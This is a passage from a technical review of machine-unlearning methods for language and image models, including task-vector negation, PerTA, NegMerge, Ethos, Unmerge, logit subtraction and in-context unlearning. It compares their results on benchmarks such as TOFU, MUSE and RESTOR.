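When a small Llama model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, 78 per cent of its answers no longer matched the truth if the vector came from the base checkpoint, the model before any instruction training. The figure was 55 per cent if the vector came from the model already trained on TOFU, and 93 per cent for the retrained model. The task has only 40 questions, so the two starting points differ by about nine answers.

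*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the work, repeats the 1 per cent task with a wider search for the best coefficients, and the gap almost disappears. The base checkpoint gives 65 per cent and the TOFU-trained model 62, compared with 78 for the retrained model. The choice of checkpoint therefore seems to matter little when the forget set is this small and the coefficients are well chosen.

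The choice of checkpoint matters more on the 10 per cent task, which has 400 questions. These results are from the revised version and are in per cent. The "earlier checkpoint" is the model just before training on TOFU.

| Model | Source of the vector | Does not match the truth | Matches the retrained model | Retained authors still known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Target model | 85 | 25 | 46 |
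| | Earlier checkpoint | 81 | 44 | 85 |
| | (Retrained model) | 82 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Target model | 80 | 27 | 51 |
| | Earlier checkpoint | 82 | 46 | 91 |
| | (Retrained model) | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | Target model | 53 | 26 | 82 |
| | Earlier checkpoint | 84 | 42 | 82 |
| | (Retrained model) | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The target model's vector made the Llama models forget, but they also lost about half of what they knew about the authors they were meant to remember. OLMo kept its knowledge of those authors but also retained much of the forget set. Rezaei and colleagues searched the same values of α and β for both kinds of vector on the Llama models, so poor tuning is an unlikely cause. The target model's vector also changed the Llama models a great deal, though not selectively, which counts against the idea that it is merely too short. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that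 the signal from the forget set becomes mixed up with other knowledge the model already has.

For the smallest model, the target model's vector had a higher forget quality than the earlier checkpoint's (0.86 versus 0.28), even though it did far more damage. Forget quality alone would therefore have been misleading.

Even the best vector in the table matched only 46 per cent of the retrained model's answers, and in the first version's 1 per cent task the base checkpoint reached 45 per cent. Some mismatch is expected, because the retrained model can only guess the genre of an author it has never read about, and a second retrained model might guess differently. Without a comparison between two retrained models, it is hard to say how much of the mismatch is due to a failure to forget.

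Rezaei and colleagues also tried the Books part of MUSE, where a vector from the target model did reduce memorization. On a scale of 0 to 100, verbatim memorization in their OLMo model fell from 49 to 13, below the retrained model's 17. This result is not directly comparable with that of Lee and colleagues, whose model had memorized far more to begin with. After the edit, a membership test could still detect that the OLMo model had been trained on the books. Privacy leakage was −84 per cent, close to the −100 before unlearning, compared with +15 for a vector from the last checkpoint before the books.

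### Reversing misinformation

RESTOR, a 2024 benchmark by some of the same researchers, tests unlearning differently. A model first trains on documents containing false statements about well-known people and other subjects, which lowers its accuracy on 1,051 factual questions about them. The unlearning method then has to get the model to state the correct facts again, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer or by giving wrong answers. The first row below comes from the 2025 version of the work and the others from the revised version. None of these vectors was used with a retain vector.

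| Model | After misinformation (%) | Vector from the misled model (%) | Vector from an earlier checkpoint (%) | Never misled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 32.1 | 35.3 | 46.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.3 | 44.5 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 37.6 | 38.5 | 47.8 | 49.8 |

The difference between the starting points is much clearer here than on TOFU, but the task was easy for the two larger models. After the checkpoint, they were trained only on the misinformation. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the same documents nearly repeats that training, so subtracting the resulting task vector brings the model almost back to the checkpoint, and a high score is expected.

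The smallest model is the better test because it learned the TOFU authors first and the misinformation afterwards, and the vector came from a checkpoint before both. Subtracting the vector restored almost all of the model's accuracy on the 1,051 questions. It also kept most of the TOFU training and repaired most of the harm that the misinformation had done to the TOFU answers. The model's probability for the right answer, relative to the alternatives, rose from 0.44 to 0.77, compared with 0.87 in the model that was never trained on the misinformation.

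### How old the checkpoint can be

A company may not have a checkpoint from just before the model was trained on the data to be forgotten. Rezaei and colleagues studied this situation with a one-billion-parameter OLMo model that had trained on 3,985 billion tokens before it learned the TOFU authors. They computed forget and retain vectors from five older checkpoints and used them to make the model forget 10 per cent of the authors.

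| Checkpoint's training so far (billion tokens) | Does not match the truth (%) | Matches the retrained model (%) | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,964 | 84 | 48 | 0.41 |
| 3,146 | 81 | 45 | 0.64 |
| 2,098 | 77 | 47 | 0.000035 |
| 1,049 | 73 | 44 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 210 | 39 | 24 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The oldest checkpoint clearly fails, but whether the others work depends on the measure. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that checkpoints trillions of tokens old still work, and GPT-4o's scores, which decline only slowly, support this. However, forget quality, which is a p-value, falls far below the usual threshold of 0.05 somewhere between 3,146 and 2,098 billion tokens. They later moved forget quality to an appendix because they found it too sensitive for clear comparisons. That complaint is fair, but a value of 0.000035 still means that the truth ratios differ detectably from the retrained model's.

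The checkpoint's age mattered less on RESTOR. With the larger OLMo model, a vector computed from the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens restored accuracy to 45.7 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for the most recent checkpoint. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements about famous people produce an unusually distinctive vector that remains usable even when the starting weights are quite different.

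Whether the checkpoint had already been trained on the data mattered more than its age. In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, then on TOFU again. Vectors computed from the two checkpoints before the first round of TOFU gave forget quality of 0.37 and 0.64. Vectors from the three later checkpoints gave at most 0.00002, even though two of them came before the second round.

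This limits the method's uses. It suits a customer database that entered training late and on a known date. It is much harder to apply to a famous novel, because quotations and summaries of the novel are likely to appear throughout the pre-training data, and the only checkpoints without any trace of it may be too early to give a useful vector. Rezaei and colleagues recommend that developers keep an index of when each piece of information appears in training.

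A more recent method, *Unmerge* (2026), takes the whole difference between the fine-tuned weights and the starting weights, usually those of a public pre-trained model. It then learns which part of that difference to assign to the forget set, aiming for the remainder to behave like a task vector from fine-tuning on the retain set alone. The developer doesn't need a separate model fine-tuned on the forget set, but still needs the starting weights.

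### Subtracting output probabilities instead of weights

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich's "Who's Harry Potter" method, from 2023, offers another way to use a model that knows the forget set too well. In the form that Lee and colleagues tested, it starts with the same two models as their task vector, the target model and the copy trained further on the forget set. It leaves both sets of weights alone and combines their predictions for each next token:

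p_new = p_target − α(p_further-trained − p_target)

Suppose the target model gives "wand" a probability of 0.60 and "hand" 0.10, while the copy trained further on Harry Potter gives them 0.70 and 0.06. With α = 4, "wand" falls to 0.60 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.20 and "hand" rises to 0.10 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.26. The method makes words less likely if the extra training made them more likely. A large α can push a token's probability below zero, in which case the token has to be treated as impossible.

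| | News, combined | News, retrained | Books, combined | Books, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | 19.7 | 20.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Knowledge memorization | 21.2 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 28.9 |
| Privacy leakage (%) | 109.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge of the retain set | 28.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 74.5 |

Verbatim memorization, which subtracting the weights had not changed, fell close to the retrained model's level on both parts. On News the method removed too much, and the model lost about half of its knowledge of the articles it was meant to keep. On Books the model stopped reciting the novels but could still answer questions about them nearly as well as before (55.7, down from 59.4). That might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but not someone who wanted the facts removed.

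These results show that the further-trained copy did contain usable information about the forget set. The coefficients also fit the explanation above. Lee and colleagues needed α = 4 on News but α = 256 on Books, where the target model already knew the text almost perfectly, so ten more passes could hardly have changed its predictions.

Cong and colleagues' method, EASE, subtracts logits instead of probabilities. It trains two small helper models, one on the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it, and the other on only those retained examples. When the main model generates text, EASE subtracts a multiple of the first helper's logits from the main model's and adds a multiple of the second's, much as Model State Arithmetic subtracts a forget vector and adds a retain vector. The helpers start as shortened copies of a model already trained on the forget set. That earlier training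 is less of a problem here than for the task vector, because EASE uses the helpers' whole output and not just the change that further training produced.

Subtracting logits has a mathematical justification. For a given question, let Δ be the logarithm of the target model's probability for an answer minus the logarithm of the retrained model's. Subtracting the true Δ from the target model's logit for every answer would give the retrained model's probabilities exactly. Nobody can know Δ without retraining, so the helpers have to estimate it. Cong and colleagues prove that if the estimate is off by at most ε for every answer, apart from a shared constant that cancels out, each resulting probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the right one. With an ε of 0.1, each probability would be at most 22 per cent too high or 18 per cent too low. The proof does not establish how large the error is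 in practice.

On the News part of MUSE, EASE scored 32.3 for knowledge memorization, compared with 31.7 for the retrained model, and kept 49.9 of the original 55.5 points on the retain set. The second helper depends heavily on well-chosen examples. In a test on TOFU, model utility was 0.63 with the retained examples closest to the forget set and 0.15 with random ones.

All these methods require running at least one extra model for every token generated. They are suppression in the sense used earlier, because they leave the target model's weights unchanged, and anyone who has those weights can run the model without the correction.

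### A test on spoken questions

A vector from a clean checkpoint can still do a lot of damage. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Liu (2026) invented about 800 people and wrote private questions about them, on topics such as phone numbers, passwords and salaries, and harmless ones about hobbies or favourite foods. A speech synthesizer read the questions aloud, with different voices for training and testing. Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts audio, on 1,000 questions of each kind, and then tried to make it forget the private answers.

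Liu computed the vector from the original Qwen model, fine-tuned on the private questions alone. Liu did not try a vector from the target model, so the experiment does not compare starting points. It shows how a vector from the original model performs when the data to forget and the data to keep concern the same people.

| λ | Private answers revealed (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) | General audio test (%) |
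|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before) | 19.5 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| 0.1 | 16.8 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 52.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 40.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 60.7 |
| (Retrained model) | 0.3 | 65.4 | 59.4 |

At λ = 0.5, the model revealed almost no private answers but also lost more than half of its harmless knowledge about the same people. Its general ability to understand speech hardly changed. When Liu plotted a text model's internal representations of the questions, the private and harmless questions overlapped heavily, while general questions formed a separate group. A vector trained on "What is Mike's phone number?" probably also encodes how to answer other questions about Mike.

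Gradient ascent did better here. When it was stopped at the point where the model revealed 1.9 per cent of the private answers, the model kept 55.1 per cent accuracy on the harmless questions, compared with 40.3 per cent for the task vector at the same level of leakage. Gradient ascent also did better on a model that had trained for twice as long and initially revealed 49.4 per cent of the private answers. Liu used very small learning rates for gradient ascent and tested it at several stages, which Ilharco and colleagues had not done in their main comparison. But the task vector had no retain vector to offset the damage. In Rezaei and colleagues' first TOFU experiments, adding a retain vector on the 10 per cent task raised the share of answers that no longer matched the truth from 63 to 81 per cent, and knowledge of the retained authors rose from 79 to 81.

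## Limiting the damage to other knowledge

In Liu's test on spoken questions, the task vector that hid people's private answers also removed more than half of the model's harmless knowledge about the same people. Such over-forgetting is the main weakness of negation for removing facts. Fine-tuning on a forget set changes whichever weights help lower the loss on that set, including weights that other answers depend on. A copy of the model that trains on 40 questions about two invented authors learns their birthplaces and genres, but it probably also learns how TOFU's answers are usually phrased and what an author's biography tends to contain. Subtracting the vector removes this general knowledge along with the facts, and the answers about the other 198 authors rely on it too.

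Cai and colleagues looked for this conflict in individual weights. On TOFU's smallest task, they took the 30 weights that subtraction would raise most and computed the gradient of the retain set's loss with respect to each. For most of them, raising the weight would also raise that loss. This is the pattern we would expect from over-forgetting, but it is only an illustration, since the model has about a billion weights.

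A smaller scaling coefficient shrinks every entry of the vector by the same factor, but Cai and colleagues found that the conflict varied across weights. Most remedies below are therefore designed to shrink or delete only the harmful parts of the vector.

### Weighting each entry

Per-parameter task arithmetic (PerTA), the method Cai and colleagues propose, gives every entry of the task vector its own multiplier. The vector comes from the original model, before any training on TOFU. For each weight, let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient on the retain set. PerTA multiplies the weight's entry in the task vector by one of these ratios before subtracting it:

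w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)  (PerTA-grad)

w = g_f² / (g_f² + g_r²)  (PerTA-fisher)

If g_f is 3 and g_r is 1, the multiplier is 3/4 = 0.75 with the first formula and 9/10 = 0.9 with the second. If the gradients are swapped, the multipliers are 0.25 and 0.1. Squaring pushes the multipliers towards 0 or 1, so it distinguishes more sharply between the weights to edit and the weights to protect. When the two gradients are equal, both formulas give 0.5.

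The ratio measures how strongly a weight matters to each set but does not account for the direction of the change. PerTA therefore shrinks an entry even when subtracting it would help the retain set. Averaging the gradients can also hide a conflict between examples. If two retained examples have gradients of 3 and −3 for the same weight, g_r is 0 and PerTA applies the entry in full, although both examples depend heavily on the weight. The Fisher information, a standard measure of sensitivity that the second formula is meant to approximate, averages the squared gradients instead. That average would be 9, and with a forget gradient of 1 the multiplier would be 0.1.

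The table shows averages over the three TOFU tasks for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality is on a base-10 log scale, so the usual threshold of 0.05 corresponds to −1.3.

| | Forget quality (log) | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.8 | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Whole vector subtracted | −6.2 | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 |
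| Half the vector subtracted | −1.8 | 0.096 | 0.439 | 0.565 |
| PerTA-grad | −0.7 | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 |
| PerTA-fisher | −0.9 | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 |

PerTA is clearly better than subtracting the whole vector, but the model still loses much of what it should retain. Extraction strength on the retain set is 0.376 with PerTA-grad, about half of the retrained model's 0.748. It falls to 0.266 on the largest task, where the model has to forget 20 authors. Some of this loss may be in wording rather than facts, because extraction strength counts only word-for-word recall.

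Model utility makes the damage look much smaller because six of its nine component scores measure knowledge of real authors and world facts, which even plain subtraction left mostly intact. The losses are concentrated in knowledge of the invented authors that the model learned about together with the forget set.

Multiplying every entry of the vector by 0.5 preserved more of the retained text than either version of PerTA and gave slightly higher utility. Much of PerTA's improvement over plain subtraction therefore comes from subtracting less. The individual multipliers improve forgetting for a similar amount of damage.

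A variant with fourth powers instead of squares allows a closer comparison with halving, because on the 5 per cent task it left about as much of the forget set extractable (0.092, against 0.090 for halving). It preserved slightly more of the retain set (0.420, against 0.396). So PerTA's multipliers seem to help a little. Cai and colleagues' stronger argument against a uniform multiplier is that the results depend heavily on choosing the right one, whereas the PerTA formulas have no such number to tune.

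On the 10 per cent task, deleting the smaller half of the vector's entries raised extraction strength on the retain set only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.136. Most of the damage must therefore come from the larger entries, which presumably cause most of the forgetting too.

With larger models, PerTA preserved more of the other knowledge but forgot less completely. In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, extraction strength on the retain set was 0.882 after the 5 per cent task, close to the retrained model's 0.992. On the forget set it was 0.164, more than twice the retrained model's 0.074, and the logarithm of forget quality was −4.5, well below the threshold. PerTA-grad also missed the threshold on the 10 per cent task with a three-billion-weight model (−1.7), though plain subtraction did far worse (−10.2).

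On the News part of MUSE, subtracting the whole vector cut the model's score for knowledge of the retained articles from 55.5 to 2.3. When asked about the half-life of a plutonium isotope, the model answered with a string of digits and broken sentences. With PerTA-fisher, it gave the correct answer of 24,000 years and scored 46.4 on the retained articles, compared with 56.0 for the retrained model. It scored 38.5 on the forget set, fairly close to the retrained model's 32.8.

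Lee and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark, where subtraction changed almost nothing. They computed their vector from the target model, while Cai and colleagues started from the original model and used a learning rate ten times higher than they used on TOFU. Subtracting a vector strong enough to make the model forget the news also destroyed the model, so the choice of checkpoint does not remove the need for something like PerTA.

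Computing the multipliers adds little time. On the 10 per cent task, the whole procedure took 6.9 minutes on one graphics processor, including 2.0 minutes for the gradients. The best method that trains the target model directly took 23.0 minutes. Using a fifth of the examples to estimate the gradients gave similar results. However, PerTA needs access to retained data, which plain subtraction uses only to choose λ.

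### Keeping the entries on which many models agree

A developer normally fine-tunes several copies with different settings, picks the best vector and discards the rest. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found that accuracy on the data to be forgotten could vary by up to 15 percentage points depending on those settings. Their method uses the vectors from all the copies. It averages the entries that have the same sign in every vector and sets the others to zero.

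Suppose three fine-tuned copies give the vectors (0.20, −0.10, −0.30), (0.10, 0.05, −0.20) and (0.30, −0.02, −0.40). The signs agree for the first and last weights but not for the middle one, so the merged vector is (0.20, 0, −0.30). When Kim and colleagues merged 30 copies, only 7 to 10 per cent of the entries stayed nonzero. If the signs were independent coin tosses, 30 copies would agree on about one entry in 537 million, so the nonzero entries reflect something the copies have in common.

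Kim and colleagues take that to be the forget set, since it was the same for every copy while the settings differed. This is reasonable, and agreement helps filter out accidental effects of training, but it doesn't separate the forget set from the knowledge around it. If every copy has to learn how to answer questions about a person's life, the corresponding entries will also agree in sign, and the method will keep them.

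The results on CLIP are consistent with a modest benefit from merging by sign. In the largest model, average accuracy on the eight tasks to be forgotten was 17.3 per cent with merging and 19.2 per cent with the best single vector, while ImageNet accuracy was 72.1 per cent with both. In the smallest model, accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten was 20.8 per cent with merging and 23.6 per cent with the best single vector. Fine-tuning the model in its linear form, the method of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, had a much larger effect. In the smallest model, it reduced accuracy with the best single vector to 8.9 per cent, and merging by sign lowered that only to 8.0 per cent.

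Kim and colleagues also tried subtracting only the entries whose signs conflicted. This lowered accuracy on a set of car models from 59.6 to 40.2 per cent, while subtracting the entries whose signs agreed lowered it to 27.4. The discarded entries therefore held considerable information about the cars, but subtracting them damaged other knowledge more.

Adding the vectors instead of subtracting them gave the clearest sign that merging reduces side effects. The merged vector raised accuracy on cars to 87.1 per cent and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 66.7 to 61.7. The best single vector raised accuracy on cars almost as much, to 86.6, but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 52.7.

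Another experiment comes closer to deleting particular records. Kim and colleagues made a small image classifier forget a random tenth of its training pictures. A classifier retrained without those pictures still recognized 94.8 per cent of them, because it had learned the same categories from the rest. The merged vector left accuracy on them at 96.6 per cent and lowered accuracy on new pictures to 92.7 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for the retrained classifier. Averaged over four measures, the merged vector came within 1.1 points of the retrained classifier, and the best single vector came within 1.6. This advantage over a single vector is small, and the method needs 10 to 30 fine-tuned copies, which means extra training unless the developer was going to make them anyway.

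### Removing shared directions

Knowledge in a neural network is usually spread over many weights, so a conflict may be easier to find in combinations of weights than in single entries. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) look for such combinations with singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's table of weights as a sum of simple components. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output. The method has four steps.

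1. Fine-tune the model on harmless data of the same kind as the unwanted data, such as polite comments from the same website, and decompose the resulting weights into U, S and V. The columns of U are the output directions and the columns of V are the input directions.
2. Fine-tune the original model on the unwanted data to get a task vector, and express each layer's change ΔW in terms of those directions as UᵀΔWV.
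3. Set every entry smaller than 3 per cent of the largest to zero, and convert the rest back into ordinary weights.
4. Add the vector for the harmless data to the original model and subtract the filtered vector.

The idea is that a trained model already has plenty of general knowledge, so fine-tuning should barely change the components that hold it, and large changes should belong to the unwanted material. This may be true when the material is new to the model. But in unlearning, the model can have already memorized the forget set. Further training then changes the components that store it very little, and the filter could delete the entries needed for unlearning.

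Gao and colleagues' main test was on toxic language, using OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta.

| | Toxic texts (%) | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| Harmless vector added, unfiltered vector subtracted | 1.0 | 12.7 |
| Harmless vector added, filtered vector subtracted | 0.0 | 12.6 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from adding the harmless vector. The filter lowered perplexity by a further 0.1 and removed the last toxic texts, but these were only two of the model's 200 texts (1.0 per cent). When Gao and colleagues used the filter without the harmless vector, perplexity was 16.6, no better than with plain subtraction. They take this to mean that the harmless data are needed to line up the directions properly. A simpler reading is that adding a second vector repaired the damage, much as the retain vector does in Model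 State Arithmetic.

They also tested the method on text that GPT-Neo, another family of language models, had memorized in its original training. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the version with 1.3 billion weights reproduced the next 50 exactly in 44.7 per cent of cases. Plain subtraction reduced this to 3.8 per cent, and subtracting the filtered vector reduced it to 4.4 per cent. Both raised perplexity from 11.3 to 11.8. The filter made no useful difference here, and there was no harmless vector to add.

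That experiment is more encouraging for plain subtraction than for the filter. GPT-2 XL, a model of similar size that had never trained on this collection of text, completed 1.9 per cent of the passages, so subtraction brought GPT-Neo close to the rate expected of a model that hadn't learned them. As in Lee and colleagues' unsuccessful test, the vector started from a model that had already seen the passages, but GPT-Neo could recite fewer than half of them, so it had more left to learn. However, perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of whether the model lost other passages from the same sources.

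In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) compare the unwanted vector with other task vectors instead of with the model's own weights. For each vector, they find the output directions it can change in a layer. A direction counts as shared if it stays almost the same when projected onto each vector's directions in turn. They remove the shared part from the unwanted vector and subtract only the rest from the model's weights.

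For two vectors, the test sets a limit on the angle φ between their directions. Projecting a direction onto one set and then the other leaves a fraction cos²φ of it. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if this fraction is above 0.85, which means φ is less than about 23 degrees. The method only works if each vector changes a limited set of directions, because vectors that change every direction would share all of them.

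Damirchi and colleagues again targeted toxicity when they tested a language model. They compared a toxic vector for Llama-2-7B with seven other fine-tuned versions of the model that they found online, trained on material such as physics books, Roman history and instructions. Subtracting only the part unique to the toxic vector lowered the score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing about social groups, from 79.1 to 32.1. Average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 35.9 to 34.2 per cent. Subtracting an ordinary task vector lowered toxicity only to 73.1 and accuracy to 31.5 per cent, but they took these figures from an earlier paper and did not tune that vector themselves.

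The other vectors in the pool determine what counts as shared. With only two of them, general performance fell faster as the researchers subtracted more, and the full pool gave the best balance. Deleting someone's phone number while preserving knowledge of their hobbies would probably require a vector trained on facts about people's hobbies, since vectors trained on a physics textbook or Roman history would not help much.

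### Training a better vector

Developers can also change the fine-tuning itself so that the vector needs less repair. Selective Knowledge Negation Unlearning (SKU), which Zheyuan Liu, Guangyao Dou and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this for harmful answers. The developer first trains the copy to give harmful answers to harmful questions, including answers that belong to other questions, so that the vector covers harmful content more broadly. Another term in the loss pushes the copy's answers to ordinary questions away from those of the original model. The developer then subtracts the vector as usual.

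Making the copy worse at ordinary questions can help the final model answer them, because subtraction reverses the change, at least while the change is small. Larger changes can damage the model whether they are added or subtracted, because of the curvature of the loss.

Repeated requests create another problem, because the curvature part of the damage depends on the square of the total change. After subtracting two vectors of the same length, this part is about twice as large as after subtracting one if the vectors are unrelated, and four times as large if they point the same way. Requests to forget similar things, such as one novel after another, are likely to be closer to the fourfold case.

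Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), a 2024 method by Dou and colleagues, makes a language model forget copyrighted books over several rounds. In each round, fine-tuning updates only the weights with large gradients on the books to be forgotten, which limits how many weights the task vector can change. The training also includes mismatched text to make the forgetting more thorough. Changing fewer weights in each round should slow the build-up of damage to other knowledge, but it cannot prevent it if successive books depend on the same weights.

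### The objection from Unmerge

Of the remedies described so far, only PerTA was tested mainly on making a language model forget facts about some people while keeping facts about others. Kim and colleagues experimented mainly on images. Ethos and the decomposition by Damirchi and colleagues were tested mainly on toxicity, although Gao and colleagues also tested Ethos on memorized passages. SKU targets harmful answers, and SSU targets the text of books. A method that can separate insults from ordinary prose may not be able to separate facts about one person from facts about another.

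*Unmerge* raises a more basic objection, that a vector fine-tuned on the forget set is the wrong starting point. Its entries overlap with directions that the retained data use, because nothing in the fine-tuning discourages this. The alternative, introduced in the previous section, is to take the whole change that training made and learn which part to remove.

For each layer, the method collects the main directions of the inputs that the forget set produces, and does the same for the retain set. It then looks for a correction that accounts for the layer's response to the forget directions while having little effect along the retained ones. The exact solution multiplies the part of the change along each forget direction by

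1 / (1 + γ + λσ²),

where σ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the retained ones, and γ and λ set the strength of two penalties. (This λ is not the scaling coefficient.) With γ = 0 and λ = 10, a direction that only the forget set uses has σ = 0 and stays in the correction at full strength. A direction with σ = 0.5 is multiplied by 0.29, and one that both sets share completely is multiplied by 0.09.

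The main tests used image classifiers that had to forget groups of five related classes, such as trees or vehicles. The combined score in the table's last column multiplies together how close each of the three accuracies is to the retrained model's, so 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over three groups.

| | Forgotten classes (%) | Retained classes (%) | New images (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
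| Plain subtraction | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 0.858 |
| Merging by sign | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 0.860 |
| Learned correction | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 0.985 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 1 |

Merging by sign was hardly better than plain subtraction here, which fits the concern that agreement between fine-tuned copies does not show which entries are necessary for the retained data. When *Unmerge* dropped the penalty on shared directions, the learned correction lost its advantage. This is the best evidence that overlap was the problem.

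The overlap between forget and retained directions was nearly complete in the early layers and fell to about half in the last ones. Leaving the first 35 to 40 layers unedited improved accuracy on the retained classes and on new images by 2 to 5 points. In Kim and colleagues' image models, too, the fine-tuned copies agreed more often in the later layers. Early layers detect edges and textures used to recognize every class, so it makes sense to edit an image model near its output.

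The learned correction failed when the forget and retain sets had the same content. In one test, the classifier had to forget half of its tree pictures and keep the other half. A retrained model recognized 70.6 per cent of the forgotten pictures and 99.9 per cent of the kept ones. After the correction, accuracy was 72.1 per cent on the forgotten half and 72.4 per cent on the kept half, so the method had weakened the classifier's recognition of trees in general. The overall score was still high (0.97) because the kept tree pictures made up only 2.6 per cent of the retain set.

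If a patient wants a medical file deleted and that file resembles thousands of others, the case is similar to that of the tree pictures. Deleting the file is most likely to damage what the model knows about the files most similar to it, but an average over the whole retain set would barely show that damage.

In the only experiment on language models, a Llama model with three billion parameters had to forget 10 per cent of the authors in the TOFU dataset.

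| | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of the right answer, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.09 | 0.633 | 0.04 |
| Learned correction | 0.13 | 0.630 | 0.20 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.650 | 0.12 |

RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, trains a model to scramble its internal activations on unwanted text. Both RMU and the learned correction passed the 0.05 threshold, and the differences between them are too small to rank them from one run. The comparison also gave the learned correction an advantage, because *Unmerge* tuned it lightly with the help of the retrained model, which a real developer would not have, but ran RMU with its default settings.

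PerTA's results on the same task are a useful comparison because the models in both papers had identical scores before unlearning. PerTA-grad reached a forget quality of about 0.02 and a utility of 0.649. It forgot less convincingly than the learned correction but did less damage to utility. Its extraction strength on the retain set was 0.432, compared with 0.899 for the retrained model. The language-model test of the learned correction did not include that measure, and utility alone might not reveal a similar loss.

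The correction also needed a substantial change to work on text. At first, the overlap between forget and retained directions was 0.87 to 0.91 out of 1, and the edit made the model forget both groups of authors at the same rate. It became selective only after the researchers removed the 1,024 strongest retained directions from the forget set's data. What remained contained so little of the change made by training that they had to multiply the correction by 64, compared with about 1 to 2.5 for images. At that strength, the edit pushes the weights far along directions that the model happens not to use for the retained authors, rather than undoing what it learned about the forgotten ones.

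## Examples with changed labels in the prompt

Computing a task vector requires a model's weights. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't get them, but it controls the prompt. Language models adapt to examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label the next review with one of those words, although its weights stay the same.

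*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses this ability to counteract training. The method puts the record that the model should forget into the prompt with a wrong label. Training on a record normally makes a model more confident in the record's label, and the wrong label is meant to cancel that increase, so that the model is exactly as confident as if it had never trained on the record.

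### A prompt for Alice's record

In the paper's example, a developer has fine-tuned a model on personal records to predict a score of positive, neutral or negative. The records included Alice's, which lists a net worth of 30K and a positive score, and she wants it deleted. The developer builds a prompt in three steps.

1. List Alice's record with a randomly chosen wrong label, here "neutral".
2. Add two, four or six other training records with their correct labels.
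3. Add the query and let the model predict the next token.

If the query is Alice's own record, the shortest version of the prompt contains the following lines. The first column is only for explanation.

| Purpose | Name | Net worth | Zip code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record to forget | Alice | 30K | 1010 | Neutral |
| Correct example | Bob | 6K | 1012 | Neutral |
| Correct example | Eve | −10K | 0001 | Negative |
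| Query | Alice | 30K | 1010 | (left blank) |

If ten people ask for deletion, the developer puts ten records with wrong labels at the top of the prompt. For question answering, they replace each true answer with a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset.

The prompt includes correct examples because a wrong label can have too strong an effect. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for Alice, and a model that never saw her record would give it 0.60. The prompt should lower the probability to 0.60, so a drop to 0.20 would be too large.

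### How LiRA-Forget works

Checking for such a match takes more than one retrained model, because two training runs can give somewhat different probabilities for the same record. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore adapted LiRA, a membership-inference test from 2022, into a test that they call LiRA-Forget. It tries to tell from a model's confidence whether the model trained on a record and then "forgot" it, or never trained on it at all. For Alice's record, it works like this:

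1. Draw ten random subsets of the data so that five contain Alice's record and five do not. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each subset. These copies are the *shadow models*.
2. Give the unlearning prompt to the five models that trained on Alice's record, and measure their confidence in her true score.
3. Measure the confidence of the other five, which have nothing to forget.
4. Fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each group's confidence values.
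5. For the confidence value being tested, divide the height of the first curve by the height of the second. This is the likelihood ratio.
6. Classify the model as "unlearned" if the ratio is above a threshold. Set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the cases in which the model never saw the record.

For a request with several records, the test multiplies their ratios. Confidence is log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true label. This is about 2.2 when p is 0.90 and 0.4 when p is 0.60.

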